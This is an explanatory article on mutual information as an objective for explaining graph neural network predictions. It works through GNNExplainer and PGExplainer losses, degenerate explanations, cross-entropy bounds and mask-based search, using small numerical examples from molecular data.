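# Mutual information as an objective for explaining graph neural networks: how explanations become degenerate and how the objective is corrected

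## What is being explained, and the quantities used to explain it

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, with some data on each. Chemists use such networks to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The networks are also used in recommendation systems and fraud detection. A trained network gives no reason for its prediction. Explanation methods try to supply one by picking out a small part of the input graph, often the part with the highest *mutual information* with the predicted class. Mutual information is a quantity from information theory that measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

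Roth (2026), in *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, gives a case of the kind of question involved. Roth's network learned from a set of 6,492 compounds with results from the Ames test, a standard laboratory assay for whether a chemical causes mutations. For one compound it predicts "mutagenic" with probability 0.94. Which atoms and bonds were responsible? The molecule contains an N-hydroxy-N-phenylacetamide group and also a plain phenyl ring, and Roth replaced each of them with fragments that usually push the output towards "non-mutagenic". With the phenyl ring replaced, 81% of the new molecules still came out as mutagenic. With the other group replaced, 92% came out as non-mutagenic. So the prediction depends mostly on the N-hydroxy group. (Whether the real compound's effect on bacteria depends on it is a separate question,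 which the network cannot settle.)

An explanation can look as good as that one and be worthless. Highlighting the phenyl ring would pick out a recognisable piece of chemistry, but replacing the ring leaves the prediction mostly unchanged. Some other fragment, fed to the network by itself, might produce a confident prediction of the opposite class. Or suppose a program highlights a carbon atom in every molecule the network classifies as mutagenic and a hydrogen atom in every other molecule. Anyone who knows this rule can tell the prediction from the highlighted atom, so the mutual information between the two is as high as it can be. But if all the molecules contain both carbon and hydrogen, neither atom is evidence of anything. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, call explanations like this atom-highlighting degenerate. The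 term is also useful for any other explanation that scores well on its objective without showing what the prediction depends on.

### From a graph to a prediction

Most graph neural networks work by message passing, a framework that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, drew up to cover at least eight earlier models. Each node i starts with a list of numbers hᵢ that describes it (for an atom: the element, the charge, the number of bonds and so on). In each round the node adds up one message from every neighbour j,

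mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ),

where eᵢⱼ describes the edge between them, and then updates its own numbers:

hᵢ ← U(hᵢ, mᵢ).

Training sets the weights inside M and U. After the last round, a readout function combines the numbers at all the nodes into a single output for the graph. The readout must give the same result for any ordering of the nodes, because the order has no meaning.

In a crude version that can be computed by hand, every node starts at 1, each message is the neighbour's value, and the update adds the messages to the node's own value. On a ring of five nodes, every node holds 3 after one round and 9 after two. The "house", a square with a triangular roof, is a very common example in this literature. After one round, the tip of its roof and the two floor corners all hold 3, while the corners where roof meets wall hold 4. After two rounds the tip holds 11 and the floor corners hold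 10, so it takes two rounds to distinguish the tip from the floor corners. One round is enough to distinguish the house from the ring, because the node values sum to 17 for the house and 15 for the ring.

Each round carries information one edge further, so after L rounds a node's numbers depend only on what lies within L edges of it. That neighbourhood, together with the paths along which messages travel, is the node's *computation graph*. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) scores subgraphs by mutual information. It starts from the observation that the computation graph fully determines the prediction at a node, so an explanation only needs to draw on that graph. This holds for *node classification*, where every node gets its own class. In *graph classification*, the whole graph gets one class and the readout draws on every node. The relevant parts may then lie far apart,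 and Ying and colleagues point out that the explanation need not be connected.

In both tasks, the last step usually turns raw scores into a probability distribution over classes. The network in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, runs three rounds, sums the results over the nodes and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. From here on, f is the network, G the input graph, Y the class that f predicts for G, and S the subgraph that an explanation method selects.

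### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

The explanation subgraph S consists of the nodes, edges or features that a method offers as the reason for the prediction. The *selector* is the procedure or network that picks S. Many selectors begin with a *mask*, which gives each edge or feature a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. A cut-off then turns these weights into a subgraph. The *complement* is the part of G outside S.

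There is more than one way to remove part of a graph. When Roth deletes atoms, the remaining ones keep the features they had in the intact molecule, so the neighbour count of an atom at the edge of the gap still includes the deleted atoms. Recomputing the features would avoid this, but it would replace part of the old molecule with an artificial new structure. An empty graph also needs a convention, and Roth uses a single node with every feature set to zero.

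S is *sufficient* if the prediction stays the same when one removes or changes the rest of G. It is *necessary* if the prediction changes when one removes or changes S. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) measures both as percentages over a set of graphs. Sufficiency, a, is how often S alone gives the original class, and necessity, b, is how often G without S gives a different one. The paper combines them as 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either is low. Explanations that are sufficient 90% of the time and necessary 10% of the time score only 0.18.

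A subgraph can easily be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" whenever a molecule contains at least one nitro group, and a particular molecule has two. Each group is sufficient by itself, but neither is necessary, because the other would remain if it were deleted. If the network instead required both a nitro group and a ring, each would be necessary and neither sufficient. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) gives a general result that covers the first example. On its measure, which deletes edges inside S, an explanation gets a necessity score above zero only if it overlaps every minimal sufficient subgraph. An explanation that highlights only one of the two nitro groups therefore scores zero, although the network does respond to that group.

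How strict a requirement sufficiency is depends on which changes to the rest of the graph are allowed. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which S is sufficient only if every graph that contains S gets the same class. The paper gives an example from text, where the word "great" is not sufficient for a positive classification because it also occurs in "not great". The same problem arises with molecules. In the MUTAG collection, 25 of 183 molecules (14%) are contained whole in another molecule with the opposite label. If a network classifies both molecules correctly, even the entire smaller molecule is not a sufficient explanation of its own class.

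The weaker reading considers only deletions from G, and most practical tests use some form of it. Weinbauer and colleagues find that it has the reverse problem: the whole graph always passes, and for some classes every subgraph does too. For example, deleting parts of a graph without cycles never creates one, so if a network correctly classifies graphs as having no cycles, even a single node or an empty subgraph passes as a sufficient explanation.

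### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain the class is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, and a certain outcome gives 0. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives the formula by counting messages. A long string of N letters, 90% a and 10% b in no particular order, can be compressed to about 0.469 bits per letter because there are only about 2^(0.469N) such strings. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged, so a low value shows that one class is likely but not which one.

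*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|S), is the average uncertainty that remains once the subgraph is known. Take 100 molecules, 50 with a nitro group and 50 without, and let S record only that difference. Suppose the network classifies 45 of the first 50 as mutagenic and 5 of the second 50. Before looking at S the classes are even, at 1 bit. Afterwards they stand at 0.9/0.1 or 0.1/0.9, and both cases leave 0.469 bits. *Mutual information* is the reduction,

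I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

In real compounds, substructures predict mutagenicity imperfectly. In Roth's data, 77% of the compounds that contain a known toxicophore (a substructure that chemists associate with mutagenicity) are mutagenic, and 76% of the compounds without one are not. These are laboratory results, so Y here is the true label, not the network's prediction. If half the compounds had a toxicophore, knowing whether a compound had one would give about 0.21 bits of information about its label.

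Mutual information is never negative, but it is an average, and knowing a feature can increase uncertainty in individual cases. Suppose a network classifies 90% of the molecules in a collection as mutagenic, so the entropy of its predictions is 0.469 bits. A fifth of the molecules contain a certain ring, and the network splits these evenly between the two classes. It classifies all the rest as mutagenic. The conditional entropy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits, so knowing whether a molecule contains the ring reduces uncertainty by 0.269 bits on average. For a molecule that does contain the ring, uncertainty rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit.

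The mutual information between a subgraph S and the predicted class Y also cannot exceed H(Y). The whole graph G determines the predicted class, so H(Y|G) = 0 and I(Y;G) = H(Y). *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) states the data processing inequality, which says that if C depends on A only through B, then C carries no more information about A than B does. A subgraph computed from G therefore carries no more information about Y than G does. The whole graph is always one of the subgraphs that maximize mutual information, so something other than mutual information has to keep S small.

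All of this treats the frequencies as known. In practice a method often feeds S to the network and uses the output, which may be off. *Cross-entropy* measures the cost of relying on it. For each graph, take minus the logarithm of the probability that f, given only S, assigns to the class it predicted for the full graph, and then average. With p for the actual frequencies and q for the network's output on S, that is −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y). The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the excess over the entropy of p, or Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)). For the 50 molecules with a nitro group, where p is 0.9/0.1, three possible outputs give these values in bits:

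| Output on the nitro group alone (mutagenic / not) | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 3.005 | 2.536 |

The outputs in the first and last rows have the same entropy, 0.469 bits, so only a comparison with p shows that the last one is wrong. Averaged over all subgraphs, the divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the conditional entropy. This average, the *mismatch term*, measures how far the network's output on S is from the true class distribution given S.

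The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. The divergence of 0.9/0.1 from 0.5/0.5 is 0.531 bits, while that of 0.5/0.5 from 0.9/0.1 is 0.737 bits. Witten also uses it to prove that mutual information cannot be negative, by showing that mutual information is the divergence of two variables' joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent. In the nitro example, the four combinations of group and class have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and each would have probability 0.25 if group and class were independent. The divergence is 0.531 bits, equal to the mutual information.

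### Finished networks and self-explaining ones

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes post hoc methods, which explain a network that has already been trained, from networks that contain their own explainer. Post hoc methods leave the weights of f unchanged, so a wrong explanation does not affect the network. According to the survey, these methods may pick up features that merely correlate with the task. Also, f was trained on whole graphs, so its response to a fragment may be a poor guide to how it used that fragment in context.

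A *self-explaining network* trains a selector and a classifier together, and the classifier receives only what the selector passes on, so the final prediction depends on S by construction. The weakness is that the selector receives all of G. It can infer the class from the whole molecule and pass on a carbon or a hydrogen as a signal, which the classifier learns to interpret because the two are trained together. A fixed network was not trained alongside the selector, so it could not have learned such a code. Kakkad and colleagues add that self-explaining networks often sacrifice accuracy for interpretability.

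### The usual test graphs

Researchers prefer to test explanations on graphs where they already know the reason for each label. Ying and colleagues built BA-Shapes by attaching 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network classifies each node by its position in a house, or as outside one, and the house is the correct explanation. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) added BA-2motifs, a graph-classification dataset in which half the graphs contain a house and the other half contain a five-node ring.

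The standard chemical example is MUTAG, where the nitro (NO₂) and amino (NH₂) groups correspond to the house, but two datasets share that name. The original has 188 nitro compounds, 125 of them mutagenic and 63 not, according to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry. Ying and colleagues use "MUTAG" for a set of 4,337 molecules, which *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) lists separately as Mutagenicity. Because the smaller set consists of nitro compounds, the presence of a nitro group carries no information about a molecule's class in that set. Weinbauer and colleagues found that the containment problem affects 14% of molecules in the smaller set but only 0.3% in the larger one.

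*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a weakness of planted answers. The network may have learned to classify the graphs without relying on the planted motif. An explanation that correctly shows what the network used would then count as a mistake.

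## Turning mutual information into a score for a subgraph

Mutual information is an average over many cases, and we computed it over a hundred molecules in the examples above. But someone who wants an explanation usually has only one molecule. GNNExplainer's objective is nevertheless defined for a single prediction. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) count GNNExplainer among the earliest and most influential explanation methods for graph networks, and name several later methods that adopted its objective.

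### The objective of GNNExplainer

Let q(y|S) be the probability that f assigns to class y when its only input is the subgraph S, and let ŷ be the class that f predicts for the full graph G. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph that solves

maximise I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S), subject to |S| ≤ K,

where K limits the size of S. (Their method can also discard some of the node features. Here S simply includes the features of its nodes.)

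They then drop H(Y). The weights of f are fixed, they argue, so this term is a constant and the choice of S cannot change it. Maximising the mutual information then amounts to minimising H(Y|S), which they write in terms of the network's own output:

H(Y|S) = −Σ q(y|S) log q(y|S).

We can compute this directly by feeding S to the network and taking the entropy of the class probabilities it outputs. Ying and colleagues describe the result as the subgraph that minimises the network's uncertainty, and add that "in effect" it maximises the probability of ŷ. These two descriptions can pick out different subgraphs, as the numbers below show.

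The last step replaces the entropy with a cross-entropy. For a single graph with predicted class ŷ, it is just

−log q(ŷ|S).

Ying and colleagues introduce this as a modification for users who want to know why the network predicts a certain class, rather than what makes it confident. They also optimise this version, and it is the only one implemented in DGL, a software library for graph neural networks. The DGL code records the most probable class on the full graph and uses minus the log-probability of that class as the prediction term of the loss. The code's entropy term is the entropy of the mask weights, not of the prediction, and it pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

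The formula keeps S and deletes everything else, so it tests whether S is sufficient for the prediction. The examples that Ying and colleagues use to motivate the objective are about necessity. They write that a neighbouring node is a good counterfactual explanation if removing it sharply lowers the probability of ŷ. In the molecule with two nitro groups, either group alone produces the right class and gets a good score, although deleting only that group would not change the class.

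### What has to vary

Whether the formula is a mutual information at all depends on what one treats as random. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the network gives these outputs on a graph G and two of its subgraphs, S₁ and S₂, of the same size:

| Input to f | Probability of A | Entropy of the output (bits) | Entropy on G minus entropy on this input (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0 |
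| S₁ | 0.75 | 0.811 | −0.089 |
| S₂ | 0.05 | 0.286 | +0.436 |

Taken literally, mutual information cannot rank S₁ against S₂, because it is zero for every fixed subgraph of a fixed graph. The predicted class is always A, so its entropy is zero and the mutual information must be too. Treating the class as a random draw from the network's output probabilities, 0.80 and 0.20, gives it some entropy, but the subgraph is still a constant. Knowing a constant doesn't reduce uncertainty about the class, so the mutual information is still zero.

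The last column of the table shows the value of the published expression if H(Y) is the entropy of the network's output on the full graph. *GNNExplainer* doesn't fully specify H(Y), but *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022), which uses the same kind of objective to find important neurons, explicitly defines it this way. The result can't be mutual information, because it is negative for S₁ and higher for S₂ than for the whole graph. No part of a graph can carry more information about the prediction than the whole graph does.

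Neuroscientists face a similar problem in measuring how much information a single stimulus carries. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2006) compares four definitions. One subtracts the entropy of a neuron's responses to the stimulus from the entropy of its responses overall. This difference averages to the mutual information over all stimuli, but it can be negative for an individual stimulus. Bezzi gives the example of a rat on a track and a neuron that is silent everywhere except at one location, where its firing rate varies. By this definition, that location can be the least informative, because the response there is the hardest to predict. The other three definitions make it the most informative. One of those three is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the responses to the stimulus from the responses overall, which is never negative and also averages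 to the mutual information. Mutual information can therefore be divided among stimuli in more than one way, and the entropy difference scores each stimulus by how predictable the response to it is.

A genuine mutual information requires G to vary. Suppose G is drawn at random from a collection of molecules, and a fixed rule selects a subgraph S from each. H(Y) is then the entropy of the predicted classes across the collection, and it can be dropped because no selection rule can change it. The difficulty is now in H(Y|S), which is the uncertainty that remains about the network's prediction *on the whole graph* when only S is known. Computing it for a given S would mean gathering all the graphs from which the rule selects S and counting how often f assigns them to each class, which gives the frequencies p(y|S). Feeding S itself to the network gives a different distribution, q(y|S), which need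 not be close to p(y|S).

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) present a method that selects input features for any kind of classifier. They define the objective over a distribution of inputs, with p(y|S) as the conditional distribution of the model's response given the selected features. They note that expectations under this distribution are impossible to compute for a general model, so they approximate it with a separate network. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) approximates the same quantity by averaging the output of f over complete graphs that resemble the training data and preserve the label information in S.

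Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, write GNNExplainer's objective with a different first term:

H(Y|G) − H(Y|S).

For a trained network this first term is also constant, so the best subgraph is the same, but the value is different. If both terms are true conditional entropies over a collection of graphs, the expression equals I(Y;S) − I(Y;G), which is the negative of the information lost by looking at S instead of G. It is at most zero, and is zero only if S loses nothing. An average above zero, like the +0.436 bits for S₂, is therefore a sign that the network's output on subgraphs is not the true distribution of its predictions given those subgraphs.

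The subgraph itself can also be random. Ying and colleagues describe the mutual information between the prediction and a distribution of subgraphs, and their search treats S as a random draw from such a distribution. Suppose the distribution picks S₁ or S₂ with equal probability, and the class is then drawn from the network's output on that subgraph. Class A has probability 0.40 overall, so the entropy of the class is 0.971 bits. The average entropy given the subgraph is 0.549 bits, so the mutual information is 0.422 bits. This is a real mutual information but a poor objective, because it is high when the subgraphs lead to different predictions and zero when the distribution puts all its probability on one subgraph. Here H(Y) also depends on the distribution being optimised, so it isn't a constant. Dropping it anyway leaves the average entropy of the network's output, which is a more usable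 objective but no longer a mutual information.

### Low entropy for the wrong class

Once H(Y) is dropped, the entropy score depends on how confident the network is when given S, not on whether it predicts the class being explained. In the table, minimising entropy selects S₂ (0.286 bits) over S₁ (0.811 bits), although the network predicts class B on S₂ with probability 0.95. The method would then present S₂ as the reason the network predicted A.

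The remark that minimising entropy in effect maximises the probability of ŷ holds for two classes if every candidate subgraph gives ŷ a probability of at least 0.5. Entropy falls steadily as that probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so the two criteria rank the candidates identically. S₂ does not meet this condition, because it gives ŷ a probability below 0.5.

With three or more classes, the remark can be wrong even when every candidate leads to the right prediction. Suppose one subgraph yields probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for classes A, B and C, and another yields 0.55, 0.45 and 0. Both favour A, the first more strongly. But their entropies are 1.371 and 0.993 bits, so minimising entropy selects the second, whose probability is split between only two classes. Ying and colleagues' own BA-Shapes dataset has four classes, so the problem could arise there.

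A very simple network can produce the two-class failure. Suppose f adds up one contribution per edge and converts the total z into a probability for A by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Four edges contribute +1 each and a fifth contributes −2.6, so the total is 1.4 and the probability of A is 0.80. If the explanation may contain only one edge, minimising entropy selects the fifth, even though it is the only edge that lowers the probability of A. By itself this edge gives A a probability of 0.07, with an entropy of 0.363 bits, while any of the others gives A 0.73, with 0.840 bits. The same happens with a limit of two edges. With a limit of three or more, the supporting edges together produce more confidence than the opposing one (0.275 bits for three of them), so minimising entropy selects supporting edges.

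So in this network the failure comes from the size limit. It could not occur without one, because the contributions for the predicted class must outweigh those against it, or the network would have predicted the other class. But a useful explanation has to be small, so some limit or size penalty is unavoidable.

He and colleagues prove that, for networks of this kind with a single linear layer and two classes, the mutual information is greatest when S consists of exactly the edges that raise the score of the predicted class. Their proof starts from H(Y) − H(Y|S), but they then write H(Y|S) as the expected value of minus the log-probability of the predicted class, which is the cross-entropy. The substitution doesn't affect their result, which sets no limit on the size of S. With a limit of one edge, as in the example, the entropy and the cross-entropy select different edges.

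### Scoring the predicted class

With the cross-entropy, S₁ scores −log₂ 0.75 = 0.415 bits and S₂ scores −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits. Lower is better, so S₁ wins by a wide margin. For a single graph, minimising −log q(ŷ|S) is exactly the same as maximising the probability of the predicted class, so what Ying and colleagues said of the entropy is literally true of its replacement. A score below 1 bit also guarantees that the network, given only S, assigns ŷ more than half the probability and so still predicts it. (Software usually works with natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the ranking.)

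In one respect, this step brings the score closer to mutual information. Take the 50 molecules with a nitro group from the earlier example, of which the network classifies 45 as mutagenic and 5 as not. The conditional entropy given the nitro group is 0.469 bits. This is also the average we get if we score each molecule by minus the log-probability of its own predicted class, which is 0.152 bits for each of the 45 and 3.322 bits for each of the 5. Using the average to score one of the 5 molecules would be badly wrong, because it would rate the nitro group as a good explanation of a "non-mutagenic" prediction. The molecule's individual score of 3.322 bits avoids this problem.

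Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. The selector that maximises mutual information over a distribution of inputs is the one that picks, for each input, the features that minimise the expected value of −log p(Y|S), where the expectation uses the model's output *on that full input*. True mutual information therefore does take the class into account. The class-blind failure arises when a method takes the entropy given one subgraph, which is correct as an average over many graphs, and uses it to score a single graph. (The theorem treats p(y|S) as fixed, whatever the selector does. A selector that lets the class influence its choice can break this assumption, and this is how label encoding becomes possible.)

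The result also depends on the class used in the formula. Suppose the true label of G is B and the network's prediction of A is a mistake. Scored by the true label, S₂ gets 0.074 bits and S₁ gets 2 bits, so the choice flips. Ying and colleagues say in a footnote that the predicted label is used to explain why the model predicts a certain class, while the true label is used to find how to make it predict a desired one. Other papers do not separate the two as carefully. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) defines Y as "the original or ground truth label" and uses one formula for both. This makes no difference on graphs that the network classifies correctly. On its mistakes, which are often the predictions most in need of explaining, using the true label leads to a subgraph that supports a class the network did not predict.

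*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, which introduced a method called PGExplainer, starts from the same mutual information but compares whole output distributions:

−Σ q(y|G) log q(y|S).

S₂ also scores worse than S₁ under PGExplainer's version, at 3.47 bits against 0.732. This version differs from GNNExplainer's on subgraphs that make the network *more* confident than the full graph does. In the five-edge network, the full graph gives A a probability of 0.80, the four supporting edges together give 0.98, and a single one gives 0.73. The four edges score better under GNNExplainer's version, which is the cross-entropy for the predicted class alone, at 0.026 bits against 0.452 for the single edge. PGExplainer's version reverses the order, with 1.180 bits for the four and 0.740 for the one, because 0.73 is closer to 0.80 than 0.98 is.

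GNNExplainer's score therefore favours leaving out any evidence against the prediction, and PGExplainer's favours a subgraph that reproduces the network's uncertainty. Leaving out the opposing evidence may be acceptable when the question is "why A?", but a reader could easily conclude that the fifth edge was irrelevant, when it lowers the probability of A from 0.98 to 0.80. He and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison had found that GNNExplainer fails to distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence. They suggest running the method again with the other class as the target, which would select the fifth edge in the five-edge network.

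### The bound and the mismatch term

The cross-entropy has a precise relation to mutual information, provided that one averages over a collection of graphs. Consider all the graphs from which the selector picks a particular subgraph s. Their average cross-entropy is −Σ p(y|s) log q(y|s). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y|s) log p(y|s) splits it in two:

−Σ p(y|s) log q(y|s) = −Σ p(y|s) log p(y|s) + Σ p(y|s) log (p(y|s)/q(y|s)).

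The first part on the right is the entropy of the class given s. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's output from the actual frequencies. Averaging over all the subgraphs that the selector produces gives

cross-entropy = H(Y|S) + mismatch term.

A divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|S). Since I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S), it follows that

I(Y;S) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

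Minimising the cross-entropy thus raises a lower bound on the mutual information, and the gap between the bound and the true value is the mismatch term. Minimising the entropy of the network's output is not guaranteed to raise such a bound. In the nitro example, the two classes are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit, and the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. The table below shows four possible network outputs on the nitro group alone, assuming that the network swaps the two class probabilities on whatever the selector picks from the other 50 molecules.

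| Output on the nitro group (mutagenic / not) | H(Y) minus output entropy | Cross-entropy | Mismatch term | Lower bound on I(Y;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.029 | 0.795 | 0.326 | 0.205 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.919 | 5.981 | 5.512 | −4.981 |

The entropy-based figure in the second column overstates the information when the network is overconfident and understates it when the network is underconfident. It is as high in the last row as in the second row, even though the network in the last row has the classes backwards. The lower bound never exceeds 0.531. In the last row the bound is negative, which makes it useless because mutual information can't be negative.

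The bound is equally uninformative for a single graph, because H(Y) is then zero and the inequality only states that zero is at least minus the cross-entropy. For a single molecule, a low cross-entropy means that the network still predicts the same class from S, which is useful to know. A claim about how much information S carries needs a collection of graphs and a selector that applies to all of them.

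Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, give the same decomposition for ordinary classifiers, with the activity of a hidden layer in place of the subgraph. They observe that training can lower the cross-entropy either by making the hidden layer more informative about the class or by changing the output stage so that its probabilities better match the true ones. A network being explained is already trained and stays fixed, so the selector can reduce the mismatch only by choosing different subgraphs.

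Minimising cross-entropy can favour a less informative subgraph. Suppose a second selector picks larger pieces that completely determine the network's predictions, so that H(Y|S) is zero and the mutual information is a full bit. Given these pieces alone, the network assigns the right class a probability of only 0.6. The cross-entropy is then 0.737 bits, all of it due to mismatch. The nitro group, with a well-matched output of 0.9, has a cross-entropy of only 0.469 bits, so it is selected even though it carries about half as much information.

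Another way to estimate p(y|S) is to fit a new network, as Chen and colleagues do. Their bound becomes exact when the new network's output equals the true conditional distribution. This approach requires extra training and changes what the score measures, which becomes how well an observer who had studied many of f's predictions could guess the next one from S. Such an observer can exploit any correlation in the data. If molecules with a certain ring nearly always contain a nitro group too, the ring predicts f's output well even if f ignores the ring and relies on the nitro group. Using f itself to estimate p(y|S) avoids this problem, but it relies on f's response to isolated fragments.

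That response is often poor, because the network learned from complete graphs. In an example from MUTAG, Zhang and colleagues show that the network classifies most complete molecules correctly but puts some explanation subgraphs on the wrong side of its decision boundary. Such a subgraph may carry much information about the prediction and still get a bad score, because its mismatch is large. The 4.32 bits for S₂ are ambiguous for the same reason. S₂ may be evidence for B, or it may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the network's output for it means little.

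A mismatch term of zero can also be a problem. If the classifier in a self-explaining network has learned the carbon-or-hydrogen code, H(Y|S) and the mismatch term are both zero, so the cross-entropy is zero and the lower bound equals the full H(Y), even though the atoms are not evidence for the class. A fixed network, by contrast, returns the same output for a lone carbon atom whichever class the selector uses it to encode. If that output is wrong for the class, the mismatch term raises the cross-entropy.

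## Searching for the subgraph with masks and penalties

There are too many subgraphs to compute the cross-entropy for each one. A molecule with 30 bonds has 2³⁰ subsets of bonds, about a billion. At a millisecond per subset, the network would need about twelve days to process them all. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer replace this search with gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network.

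### From edges to weights

Gradient descent works on quantities that can change by small amounts, whereas an edge is either present or absent. Ying and colleagues therefore use a mask, and the network multiplies every message along an edge e by the edge's weight wₑ. To keep wₑ between 0 and 1, they compute it as σ(mₑ), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and mₑ can be any number. The search then runs as follows:

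1. Set every mₑ to a small random number, so that all the weights start near 0.5.
2. Run the network on the weighted graph, with the network's own parameters frozen, and compute a loss.
3. Work out how the loss changes with each mₑ, and move each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Go back to step 2, typically 100 times in all.
4. Discard the edges with low weights. The remaining edges form S.

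In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for graph networks, the loss for edges is

−log q(ŷ|G_w) + 0.005 Σ wₑ + (1/|E|) Σ h(wₑ),

where G_w is the weighted graph, |E| is the number of edges and h(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w). (Logarithms in this section are natural ones.) The first term is the familiar cross-entropy. The second is a size penalty, which charges 0.005 for each whole edge. The third is the mask entropy, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1: h is 0.693 at a weight of 0.5, 0.325 at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at either end. DGL has the same terms with the same default coefficients.

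Node features have their own mask, with a penalty coefficient of 1.0 on its average and 0.1 on its entropy. Multiplying by a weight works less well for features because zero can be an informative value. For example, an atom's charge of zero stays zero whatever its weight, so the search cannot identify it as important. Ying and colleagues avoid this by replacing masked features with values drawn from the data, but PyTorch Geometric only multiplies the features by their weights.

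### What an edge has to gain

Suppose that adding an edge raises the probability of the predicted class from 0.800 to 0.816. The log-probability rises by about 0.02. If the size penalty is 0.05 per edge, the coefficient PGExplainer uses, the penalty exceeds this gain and the search drops the edge. With the libraries' default of 0.005 for GNNExplainer, the search keeps it.

The gain also depends on which other edges are present. In the five-edge network of the previous section, four edges each add 1 to the score for class A and the fifth subtracts 2.6. The first supporting edge raises the log-probability of A by 0.380, the second by 0.186, the third by 0.078 and the fourth by only 0.030, although the four are identical. The best subgraph therefore changes with the penalty:

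| Size penalty per edge | Supporting edges kept | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |

At a penalty of 0.05, the explanation shows three edges, and a reader cannot tell that the missing edge has exactly the same function. At 0.4, the best subgraph is empty. The objective does not determine which row is right. The PyTorch Geometric documentation advises adjusting the coefficient to the average number of neighbours per node, whereas Ying and colleagues used the same coefficients in all their experiments.

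The balance between the two penalties also depends on the graph's size, because the code sums the size penalty over the edges but averages the mask entropy. Moving one edge's mask value from 0.5 to 0 or 1 lowers the entropy term by 0.012 in a graph with 60 edges and by 0.0007 in a graph with 1,000. The size penalty is 0.005 per edge in both graphs.

### Averages of graphs and fractions of edges

Ying and colleagues justify the weights by treating wₑ as the probability that a random subgraph contains edge e. They want to minimise the average loss over these random subgraphs, but they compute the loss on a single weighted graph, which is the average of the subgraphs. They connect the two using Jensen's inequality, under which the value of a convex function (one that curves upwards) at the average is no greater than the average of its values.

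Under the convexity assumption, the loss on the weighted graph is a lower bound on the average loss over random subgraphs, although Ying and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. A low loss on the weighted graph therefore doesn't guarantee a low average loss. For example, if each of the four supporting edges has a weight of 0.347 and the opposing edge has a weight of 0, the network assigns A a probability of 0.80 on the weighted graph, for a loss of 0.22. The average loss over the random subgraphs is 0.29, partly because 18% of them are empty. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption fails for real networks, in which case neither bound is guaranteed, but they report that the procedure often finds good explanations in practice.

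They also assume that the random subgraph includes or omits each edge independently of the others. Suppose the network needs both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of at least one nitro group in the molecule with two such groups. A distribution that picks one group or the other with equal probability always supplies a complete group. If each of the four bonds is instead included independently with the same probability of 0.5, the subgraph contains a complete group only 44% of the time. Because independent weights can't represent a choice between the groups, the search has to keep both or settle on one. If the groups are equivalent, which one it settles on depends on the random starting weights. The search does partly account for combinations, because the gradient for each edge depends on the current weights of the others.

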